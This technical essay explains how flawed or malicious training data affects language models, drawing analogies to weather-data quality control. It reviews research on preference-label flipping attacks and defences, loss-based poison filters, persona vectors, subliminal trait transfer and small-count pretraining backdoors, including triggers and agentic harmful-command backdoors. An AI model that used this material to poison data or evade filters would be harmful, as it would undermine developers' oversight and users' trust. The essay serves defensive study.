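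The result can be worse for users even on average, because a binary label doesn't record how much a person cares. Suppose the brief answer is worth one point more to each of 70 people, and the thorough answer is worth five points more to each of the other 30. Giving everybody the brief answer gains 70 points in total, while giving everybody the thorough answer would gain 150. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, question whether standard training methods satisfy users on average when their preferences differ. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, assess RLHF more favourably when the training limits the size of rewards.

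Forecasters can reduce representativeness error with a finer grid. The closest equivalent for feedback data is a model that gives separate scores for different groups or individuals, as in Li and colleagues' personalised predictions. A developer can build one only if the dataset still contains the minority's labels and a record of who gave them.

### What agreement is worth

Where a pair does have a right answer, other annotators can rescue a label that contradicts the background, as in a buddy check. Suppose that the background gives odds of 49 to 1 against response B, and that annotators are right 90% of the time. A vote for B is then nine times as likely if B really is better. After n independent votes for B, and none for A, the odds in its favour are

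9ⁿ / 49.

One vote for B gives it a probability of 0.16, two give 0.62 and three give 0.94. Two extra votes can therefore overturn a background prediction made with 98% confidence. If the background was overconfident and its confidence should have been 85%, a single vote for B is enough, raising the probability to 0.61.

These figures hold only if the annotators' errors are independent, and the same condition applies to committees of reward models. Three annotators who share a bias may in effect be giving one judgement. If that judgement is right 90% of the time, their three votes count as one and the probability of B is back to 0.16. If they are following an employer's hint that is unrelated to which response is better, their votes provide no evidence and the probability stays at 0.02.

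A developer usually won't know whether the votes are independent, so the next table gives the probability of B after three votes for it, for different chances that all three came from one shared judgement.

| Chance of a shared judgement | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.16 |

Adding more votes doesn't solve this. With a 10% chance that the votes reflect a shared judgement, ten unanimous votes for B give a probability of only 0.45 that B is better, which is lower than with three unanimous votes. Ten independent people who are each right 90% of the time would all choose the better response only 35% of the time, so perfect agreement makes a shared source more likely.

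*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes three studies of whether designers can get people to express their preferences in ways that better fit a model's assumptions. Screening annotators by agreement could have a similar effect, even if employers don't intend it. If annotators know they may lose work for disagreeing, they have a reason to guess what the majority or the reward model would choose. Their labels will agree more often, but each additional label will provide less evidence. A developer who wants annotators to catch the background model's mistakes should judge them on repeated questions and clear-cut cases, and keep the model's output hidden from them.

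## Preference labels flipped by an attacker

Unlike a careless annotator, an attacker can choose the flips that most harm the model and avoid those that a check would flag. In one experiment on 160,000 preference pairs, reversing 30% of the labels at random had a modest effect on the trained model, while reversing a deliberately chosen 30% had about seven times the effect.

The researchers who ran this experiment propose a defence that calculates, before training, how much damage each label could do if it were false. It then removes the most dangerous labels without checking whether they were reversed. This undid most of the effect of one attack but made another slightly worse.

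### Tampering that a check can and cannot catch

In April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded an unusual spike on a day when somebody had bet $119 that the city would pass about 18 °C. The bet made a profit of $21,398. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an analytics firm found no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Météo-France technicians inspected the station and the forecasting office then complained to the airport police. Police were still investigating when these reports appeared. If somebody did heat the sensor, the attack was crude and a buddy check should catch it.

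A more careful attacker would keep every change within the errors that the check allows. A departure test only checks whether an observation is possible under the background model, so it cannot detect a false observation that is also possible under that model. Power grids have the same weakness. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows a grid's configuration can falsify meter readings without triggering the usual test for bad data.

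Similarly, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, found that deliberate changes to an AI weather model's input could seriously alter its forecast while being small enough to pass for normal error. They consider ordinary quality control inadequate against such changes. Even an idealised statistical test, given the exact size of the normal errors, detected only about 3% of the attacks or fewer. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, report that another model is also vulnerable to deliberate changes, although random noise hardly affects its forecasts. Both studies altered the gridded state from which the forecast starts, so they didn't test whether false raw observations would have the same effect after a weather centre had screened and assimilated them.

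An attacker can more easily hide tampering in preference labels, because either response could plausibly win many of the comparisons. Suppose that a reward model gives response A a 60% chance on each of 1,000 pairs. Honest annotators would choose A about 600 times, with a standard deviation of about 15. If an attacker reverses 60 of the labels for A, no single reversed label looks odd, since 40% of honest labels favour B anyway. But the total for A falls to about 540, almost four standard deviations too low. A developer could notice this drop, but only by grouping the pairs by the feature that the attacker cared about, such as mentions of a certain product.

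### What one reversed label does

The proposed defence relies on a property of log-linear DPO, a simplified form of DPO. A fixed model turns each prompt and response pair into a list of numbers called features, ψ. Training adjusts only a list of weights, θ, and the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ).

Let v be the features of the labelled winner minus those of the loser, and let z be the same quantity as in the earlier section on loss functions, positive when the model agrees with the label. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

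−β[1 − σ(z)]v with the original label, and βσ(z)v with the label reversed.

The difference is βv for any z. When z is 2, the model agrees with the original label, which pulls towards its winner with a strength of 0.12, in units of βv. The reversed label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.88. When z is −2, the model disagrees with the original label, and the two strengths are 0.88 and 0.12. The total change is 1 in both cases, so a false label shifts the gradient by the same amount whether or not the model agrees with it.

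The size of this shift, β‖v‖, is the pair's impact score. A developer can calculate it before training and without knowing which response should have won. Reversing the label turns v into −v, which has the same length, so an attacker can't lower a pair's score by flipping its label. If every feature list has length 1, the score is 0.45β for two responses with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and β for two with a similarity of 0.5. A false label on the second pair could therefore do more than twice as much damage.

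### How many labels an attacker needs

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use this property to calculate a minimum number of flips. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular target policy. Let G be the length of the gradient of the loss on the clean data, evaluated at that target. The reversed labels must cancel this gradient to within some tolerance ε. Since feature lists have a length of at most 1, one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, which gives

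number of flips ≥ (G − ε) / 2β.

G is a sum over all the pairs, so it generally grows with the dataset. For example, if β is 1, the tolerance is negligible, and 100,000 pairs contribute an average of 0.02 each in the same direction, then G is 2,000 and the attacker needs at least 1,000 flips. With 200,000 similar pairs, the minimum is 2,000 flips. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, in which an attacker who adds new pairs instead of reversing old ones must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. Collecting more data therefore helps against an attacker who can corrupt a fixed number of labels, but not against a contractor who supplies a fixed share of them.

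Flips also have to work together. If B is the highest impact score and μ is the highest cosine similarity between the shifts from any two pairs, ignoring sign, then K flips can move the gradient by at most

B √[K + μK(K − 1)].

With B = 1, 100 flips can produce a shift of at most 10 if μ is 0, 33 if it is 0.1 and 100 if it is 1. If G − ε is greater than this limit, no choice of K labels can reach the target. But in a large dataset, two pairs about nearly the same question could bring μ close to 1, and the limit would then be little better than one based only on the number of flips. The limit also applies only to a particular target, and an attacker who can't reach it may still do harm.

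### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

In October 2026 the same three researchers proposed two defences, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The developer chooses K, an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the highest impact scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives those K pairs less weight. The pair with rank r, counting from the highest score, gets the weight

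exp[−(K + 1 − r) / τ].

In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The highest-scoring pair had a weight of 0.09, the one halfway down the list had 0.30, and the last had almost its full weight.

Neither method checks whether a label is plausible. The equivalent in weather forecasting would be to ignore the stations with the most influence on the analysis, whatever they reported. That could have removed the faulty Antarctic station, which had no neighbours to offset it, and also the isolated ships that first met the storm Martin.

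The researchers split the resulting error in the gradient into two parts:

- the defence's own bias, which is the difference between training with and without the defence on clean labels
- the surviving attack, which is the difference between training with the defence on attacked labels and on clean ones.

Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores and δ the next highest score. For Trim-K, the first part (the defence's own bias) is at most (Kδ + S)/N, and the second (the effect of the surviving attack) is at most Kδ/(N − K). Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1.5 and the rest have 0.3. With K = 50, the surviving attack can shift the average gradient by at most 0.016, compared with 0.075 under ordinary DPO. But the limit on the defence's own bias is 0.09, which is more than the largest shift an attack could cause without any defence.

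In general, the worst attack on ordinary DPO shifts the average gradient by S/N, and the limit on Trim-K's bias alone is never smaller than that, so the formula can't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Trimming helps when its actual bias is far below the limit, which happens if the deleted pairs would have taught the model much the same as the remaining ones.

### Results with 30% of labels reversed

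The main experiment used preference pairs derived from Reddit. The researchers reversed 48,000 of the 160,000 training labels, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of what happens in practice. They chose the labels at random, by highest impact score, or to push the model towards a particular target. They gave the defences the correct K.

The trained policy was a list of 384 weights applied to the features from a small, frozen language model. To measure how far the attack had moved the policy, the researchers took 5,000 new prompts with 100 candidate responses each and compared its probabilities with those from ordinary DPO on the original labels. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical. With only two candidates, a change from 70–30 to 60–40 would give a divergence of 0.02, and a change from 70–30 to 50–50 would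 give 0.08. The divergence does not measure whether the model's answers are worse.

Some runs also included a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

| Training method | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
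| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker reversed exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. It removed the whole attack, and the remaining divergence of 0.018 came entirely from the defence's own bias, since Trim-K produced the same figure on the original labels. Soft-Trim-K had a smaller bias of 0.007 on the original labels, but it let some of the attack through.

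Against the targeted attack, both methods did worse than no defence unless they also used the penalty. Trim-K deleted the 48,000 pairs with the highest scores, but these included only 42% of the reversed labels. About 27,800 of the deleted pairs had correct labels, so 58% of the deletions were false rejections. About a quarter of the remaining labels were false, and Trim-K had removed many of the correct labels that would have counteracted them most strongly. With random flips, about 70% of the deletions were false rejections.

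With the penalty, the divergence under the targeted attack was 0.118 for Trim-K and 0.123 for Soft-Trim-K. The proper baseline is DPO with the same penalty, which had a divergence of 0.130. Trimming therefore reduced the divergence by 9.3% and soft trimming by 4.9%. The penalty accounts for more than nine tenths of the total improvement over ordinary DPO.

The penalty works by making the training problem more stable. If μ is now the minimum curvature of the loss, a gradient error of Δ can move the final weights by at most Δ/μ. A penalty of strength λ changes this limit to

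(Δ + λR) / (μ + λ),

where R is the furthest that the weights move from their starting values during training. The larger denominator reduces the effect of the attack, while λR is the added cost of holding the model back.

That drawback was considerable. The clean model and the attacker's target were equally far from the starting weights, in opposite directions. They were 40.3 apart, so the starting weights were about 20.1 from the clean model. Under attack, Trim-K with the penalty finished 21.2 from the clean model and Soft-Trim-K finished 21.5 from it. By this measure, a model left at its starting weights would have been slightly closer to the clean one.

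### Methods that judge labels by surprise

The researchers also tested DR-DPO, an earlier method that resembles a departure test. It weights each label in proportion to the model's current probability for the labelled winner, so a label that the model gives a 2% chance gets about a fiftieth of the weight of one with a 98% chance. KLDPO does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to labels with an above-average loss. Its designers meant it to handle changes in the population whose preferences the model serves.

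| Training method | Original labels | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

DR-DPO did worse than ordinary DPO whenever there were false labels, and under the targeted attack it ended up almost four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. The model probably learned from the attacker's labels early in training, so the correct labels became the surprising ones and DR-DPO reduced their weight. Bounded losses, such as the flip likelihood, could fail in the same way. A reward model trained on separate, trusted labels wouldn't have this particular problem, but the experiment didn't include one.

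rDPO, which the researchers gave the true flip rate, was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Its correction assumes random flips, so under the targeted attack it probably amplified the attacker's pattern.

KLDPO was better than both penalised trimming methods against the targeted attack. WDPO, which limits how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the features, did slightly better, at 0.103. But KLDPO and WDPO both moved the model almost as far when there was no attack. A developer using either one would accept that change permanently in return for protection against an attack that might never happen.

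### When the defence costs more than the attack

An attacker who controls 30% of the labels would be unusual. In a smaller experiment, with 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets, the researchers varied the size of the targeted attack. They measured divergence on only two candidates per prompt, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. Each cell in the next table gives the result for ordinary DPO first, then for Trim-K with the penalty.

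| Labels reversed | Reddit | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

At 5%, the defended model was at least twice as far from the clean model as the undefended one on every dataset. The attack was also weak at this level and fell far short of cancelling the gradient at its target, as expected from the minimum number of flips. The defence was clearly worthwhile only from 20% upwards. Without the penalty, Trim-K was no better than ordinary DPO at any level on any dataset.

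The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence deletes more correct labels. The researchers fixed the attack at 20% and selected the K that brought each model closest to the clean one on a validation set. Only 15 of the 36 selected values were at least 20%. For Trim-K without the penalty, the selected K was usually zero, which means no trimming. A real developer couldn't select K this way, because it requires a model trained on labels known to be clean.

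Another test compared deleting pairs by impact score with deleting the same number at random, a control that PrefCleanBench lacked. Both methods kept the penalty. Deleting by impact score gave a lower divergence in all ten trials of both the high-impact attack (by 0.028 on average) and the targeted attack (by 0.009). Random deletion gave a lower average divergence on clean data (by 0.009) and with random flips (by 0.004). Pairs with high scores seem to be more useful than average when their labels are correct, so removing them when there has been no attack does more harm than removing the same number of ordinary pairs.

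### From fixed features to language models

The impact score depends on which features the developer uses. In the main experiment, 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs had a score of exactly zero. The feature model read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and response combined. Long prompts probably left no room for the response, so both responses had identical features. Reversing such a label could do no damage in this experiment, but it could harm a language model that reads the whole text.

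When a full language model learns from preference labels, its internal features also change. The shift caused by a reversed label then depends on the model's current state, so a score calculated before training goes out of date. The researchers tested a very small neural network, with eight hidden units on top of frozen features, and reversed 30% of the labels in a targeted attack. Trim-K with the penalty had a divergence of 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for ordinary DPO. Recalculating the scores every 500 training steps reduced the divergence of Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106. Without the penalty, Trim-K again did worse than no defence, at 0.297, and recalculation lowered this only to 0.294.

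## Poisoned training examples that resemble ordinary ones

An attacker who writes a whole training example, and not just a preference label, controls every word and can make it look ordinary. Developers can use a model to look for such examples by discarding the text to which it assigns the lowest probability, comparing each answer with the one the model would have given, or searching for signs of a particular attack. None of these methods reliably catches well-disguised poison. In a 2025 test, discarding the least probable half of the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as deleting half at random would have.

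### Discarding the most surprising examples

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it. The loss of a training example is the model's average surprise at the answer:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier text),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. A loss of 0.1 means that the model gave a typical token a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 3 means about 5%. The loss therefore works as a departure. A loss filter ranks all the examples and discards those at the top.

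In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. In total, 100 of the examples were poisoned and had wrong labels. After two passes through the data, the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss included half of the poisoned examples. Retraining without that 6.3% cut the attack's success rate from about 93% to 35%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell by 3%.

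That is about eight times better than chance. But 6.3% of 5,000 examples is about 315, and only 50 of those were poisoned, so about five out of six deletions were false rejections.

The result also depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss.

| Passes through the data before measuring | Share of data to discard to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

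Random deletion would need to discard 50%. By the sixth pass, the model had learned the poisoned examples and no longer found them surprising.

Developers can also use this delay without deleting any data, by stopping training early. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes instead of ten, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, but ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower. They tested the loss filter only on mislabelled poisoned examples. Attacks with correctly labelled examples succeeded 56% of the time, and those examples would probably be harder to find by their loss.

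The 2025 test comes from *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, by Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh. Their poison teaches a model to refuse questions about a harmless subject. They used 10,000 training examples, 100 of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss would have removed about 48 of the poisoned examples and 4,952 good ones.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the filter failed because the model could already refuse harmful requests, so further refusals did not produce a high loss. This is plausible, but they had also trained the model for six passes before measuring the loss. At that stage, Wan and colleagues' filter was no better than chance even on mislabelled examples. Measuring the loss earlier might have caught more of the poison.

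### Correct examples that are rare

The correct examples that a loss filter deletes tend to be unusual, because a model's loss is highest on the kinds of examples that were rare in its training data. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate model has to learn from many of these examples, including some that turn out to be useless.

Suppose a dataset of n photographs contains a single picture of an unusual bird. Learning its label should reduce the model's error rate by about 1/n if about one in every n future photographs shows the same species, but brings no benefit if nothing like the picture ever appears again. The model can't distinguish these cases from one picture, so to recognise rare species it also has to memorise useless oddities.

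Feldman defines how far a model has memorised the label of example i as

P(correct label after training on all the data) − P(correct label after training on all the data except i).

A value near 1 means that the model gets an example's label right only because it trained on that example. A model trained on the rest of the data would have predicted something else, so a filter trained on the same data would probably flag the example.

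Feldman then calculates the cost of leaving such examples unlearned. If m is the expected number of examples that are the only ones of their kind and that the model gets wrong, then

extra error ≥ τ × m,

where τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once. In a numerical illustration, there are 50,000 kinds of example, and the frequency of the i-th most common is proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that ignores them all has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15% with ten classes.

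Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorising but don't necessarily remove it. If there are two possible labels and the recorded one is 90% likely to be right, its probability exceeds the other's by 0.8, and ignoring the example does 0.8 times as much harm as it would with perfect labels. When there are many other examples of the same kind, comparing them can reveal a wrong label, as comparing neighbouring stations does in a buddy check. A loss filter is therefore most dangerous where examples have no neighbours, like the ships that first met the storm Martin.

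Experiments support much of this argument. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that image classifiers memorise outliers and mislabelled pictures, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar test pictures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples may also help a model combine rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors may harm a model when many labels are wrong, and that the theory may not apply as well to more typical datasets.

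Mislabelled examples are hard to filter out. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that during training they are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups.

### A second model trained on separate data

In 2022 Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tried to separate useful surprises from useless ones with a second model. Their method, RHO-LOSS, was mainly a way to speed up training. It gives each example the score

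reducible loss = loss under the model in training − loss under a second model trained on separate data.

If both models give an example's label a low probability, the label is probably wrong or unpredictable. If only the model in training does, the example probably contains something that model could learn. At each step, the method draws a large batch and trains on the highest-scoring tenth. The probabilities in the next table are invented.

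| Example | Probability from model in training | Probability from second model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 95% | 90% | −0.05 |
| Correct, not yet learned | 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Wrong label | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Correct but rare | 2% | 3% | 0.41 |

A loss filter would discard the last two examples. RHO-LOSS picks out the second, but it can barely distinguish the rare example from the wrong label, because the second model was also trained on few examples like the rare one.

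RHO-LOSS dealt well with random mistakes. Mindermann and colleagues changed 10% of the labels at random in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. RHO-LOSS reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for training on randomly selected examples and 28% for training on the examples with the highest loss. On Clothing-1M, a set of about a million images with unreliable labels from the web, RHO-LOSS reached 72%, compared with 70% for random selection, and it matched random selection's accuracy in about one-eighteenth of the steps.

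In another test, 80% of the images came from 20% of the classes. RHO-LOSS chose somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did. Mindermann and colleagues considered this an advantage, since common classes matter more to average accuracy. But they warn that the method might neglect minority groups, and suggest training the second model on data that represents every group fairly. For a rare subject, that requires trusted examples, and the developer has few of them.

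Training the second model on a separate dataset does not necessarily protect against poisoned examples. If both datasets come from the same source, the second model may learn the poisoned answers too, and the method will then treat them as worth learning. The method also requires extra computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists training the second model, recording its loss on every example, and running the main model on each large batch to choose what to train on.

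### Departures along one direction

The loss measures every kind of surprise at once. A developer worried about a particular trait, such as flattery, can instead use persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, to measure how far each training answer would move the model towards that trait.

As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as lists of numbers called activations. Lambert explains that a personality trait corresponds to a direction in these activations, which an automated procedure can find from a description of the trait. The persona vector v is the average activation for responses that show the trait minus the average for responses that don't. For a prompt x and a training answer y, the measure is

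projection difference = [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v / ‖v‖,

where a stands for the activations and y′ is the answer that the model would have given before training. The part in square brackets is a departure, with the model's own answer as the background. Multiplying it by v / ‖v‖ keeps only the part that lies along the trait's direction.

For example, suppose there are only two activations and the trait's direction is (0.6, 0.8). One training answer differs from the model's own by (3, 1), so its projection difference is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Another differs about three times as much, by (8, −6), but its projection difference is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. A correct answer about an obscure bird could be very improbable under the model and still pass a check for flattery. This makes the method less likely than a loss filter to reject an example just because it is rare.

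The measure predicts that training on high-scoring examples will shift the model's personality towards the trait. According to Lambert, it can identify individual examples likely to do this, including some that content filters based on language models miss.

A large projection difference still doesn't prove that an example is bad. A forecast is an estimate of the truth, but developers fine-tune a model because they want its answers to change. If they are teaching a curt model to be friendlier, good examples will all differ from its usual answers in the same direction, and that direction may overlap with flattery.

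The measure also has a sign, so averaging it over a whole dataset can reveal a shift too small to notice in one example, such as that caused by reversed labels on close pairs. If the projection differences have a standard deviation of 1 and poisoning raises them all by 0.05, the average of 10,000 examples will be five standard errors too high. A developer can detect this if they know what the average should be without poison. Averaging could therefore expose the kind of small, repeated error that moved ECMWF's analysis in Antarctica, but it won't identify which examples to delete.

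The developer may not need to delete any examples. Lambert also describes applying a persona vector during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the data without moving in that direction and does not learn the unwanted trait. ECMWF's bias correction is similar.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A developer has to know which trait to look for before measuring a projection difference. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows how hard it can be to identify that trait from the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a case in which a model with a strong preference for cats generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the same preference, although the data never mentioned cats.

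The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families, and its strength depends on the training set-up. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the trait can disappear if the instructions given to the model differ between training and testing.

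Where the effect does occur, reading the data doesn't reveal it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models read hundreds or thousands of the examples and still could not identify the trait. The researchers did find a detectable signal inside the model, where the training gradients from the data lined up with the trait's direction. But they say they would probably have missed it if they had not already known the direction.

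Egan and colleagues try to find the direction without knowing the trait. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one suspect source, and record how each dataset changes the weights. The datasets cover different tasks, so they teach different skills to different degrees, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

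S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S holds the variances and covariances of the changes between datasets. In effect, the formula favours directions in which the change is consistent.

Suppose four datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along the direction of a hidden trait, and by 2, 6, 6 and 10 along that of a useful skill. The average change is six times as large for the skill, but the variance is 0.005 for the trait and 8 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance therefore gives 200 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill. A barometer whose recorded altitude is wrong can be detected in a similar way, because its error stays the same while the weather changes.

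The method recovered hidden animal preferences from a 7-billion-parameter model, and removing the estimated direction suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. But the method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so the developer has to exaggerate that direction in the model and see how its behaviour changes. A harmless writing style shared by all the datasets might look as consistent as a hidden trait.

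Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instead search for a readable prompt that would explain the dataset. Their method reliably named the hidden trait in the standard experiments and also detected subliminal learning effects in real preference data. Like Egan and colleagues' method, it examines the dataset as a whole rather than one example at a time.

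### Filters that knew about the attack

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested whether filters could stop a related kind of poison that also works across model families. The poisoned datasets contained short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests. Models trained on them came to express fondness for one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

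The main tests compared six defences:

- deleting 10% of the examples at random, as a control
- flagging examples with unusually frequent words, compared with a standard dataset
- the same test, compared with a clean version of the poisoned dataset
- a judge model that looked for suspicious themes without knowing about the attack
- a judge model that knew the target and how the attack worked
- having another model paraphrase every answer.

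The researchers then asked the trained models 50 versions of a question about their favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. The last three columns of the next table show how often GPT-4.1 named it after training on the poisoned data with three of the defences.

| Target | Poison caught by word test with clean reference | Poison caught by informed judge | Named after random deletion | Named after informed judge | Named after paraphrasing |
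|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.4% | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 4.4% | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 4.3% | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filters caught almost none of the poisoned examples. The uninformed judge caught at most 1.2% of them, yet it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. The informed judge mostly flagged examples based on their subject matter. The examples it removed from the United Kingdom data included a correct answer naming Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Jane Eyre*.

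The same kinds of filter worked well on older attacks. In one dataset, the poisoned examples contained a strange trigger word, and both the word test and the judge caught all of them. In another test, an informed judge removed all 1,035 examples with a hidden code and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Filters can therefore work when poison leaves a recognisable mark, and a developer would be wrong to abandon them because of this one attack.

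Paraphrasing had a larger effect than the filters. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed judge marginal, but for GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% and of Stalin from 59% to 22%. Mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Each percentage is based on only 50 questions, so its standard error is up to 7 percentage points.

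The researchers also tried five other defences on GPT-4.1 mini. Four of them convert each example into a list of numbers and look for clusters or outliers, and none stopped the attack for any target. The fifth was a classifier trained on actual poison for the same four targets, an advantage no real developer would have, and it stopped the attack only when the target was Stalin.

Filtering was especially hard in these tests because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so methods that look for outliers had no ordinary majority to compare against. Even a filter that caught half the examples would have left only poisoned ones, and the strength of the effect depended on the poison's share of the data. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Adding clean data from another source may therefore help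 more than filtering. However, the informed judge and paraphrasing also failed in a test where half the data was clean and the preference appeared only when a prompt mentioned a certain subject.

Testing the trained model was more informative in simple cases. When researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a judge noticed something odd in all tests of poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference depended on the prompt's subject.

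### When a few hundred documents are enough

Adding clean data does not prevent some poisoning attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poison made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

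Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) later confirmed the pattern for models that use software tools. No attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data, and successful attacks became common at about 1,000.

The difference from *Phantom Transfer* may arise because ordinary answers may weaken a model's general bias in favor of Reagan. But if a trigger phrase never appears in the clean data, the model has no clean examples of how to respond to it. Feldman's argument also suggests that a model that can learn a rare species from one photograph can probably learn a rare trigger from a few hundred documents, and that preventing it from learning the trigger may make it worse at learning the species.

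Because so few documents are poisoned, even a low false-rejection rate can remove far more good documents than poisoned ones. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens came from about 260 million documents, of which about one in a million was poisoned. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of good documents would delete 2.6 million of them to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. To reduce the poisoned documents from 250 to 100, the number that had no effect, it would have to catch 60% of them. If there were 2,500, it would have to catch 96%.

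This poison might be easy to catch, since gibberish has a very high loss, but Souly and colleagues did not test filters. They also did not test whether the effect would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

More complicated behaviour seems to need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied poison that makes an AI agent run a harmful command. The effect survived the later training, but it was weak. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many documents gave 0.8%, so the difference is probably chance.

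The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied poison that makes a model favour one company over another, and found that later training removed more of the effect in larger models. Its largest models were smaller than Hu and colleagues', and its poison had a different purpose.

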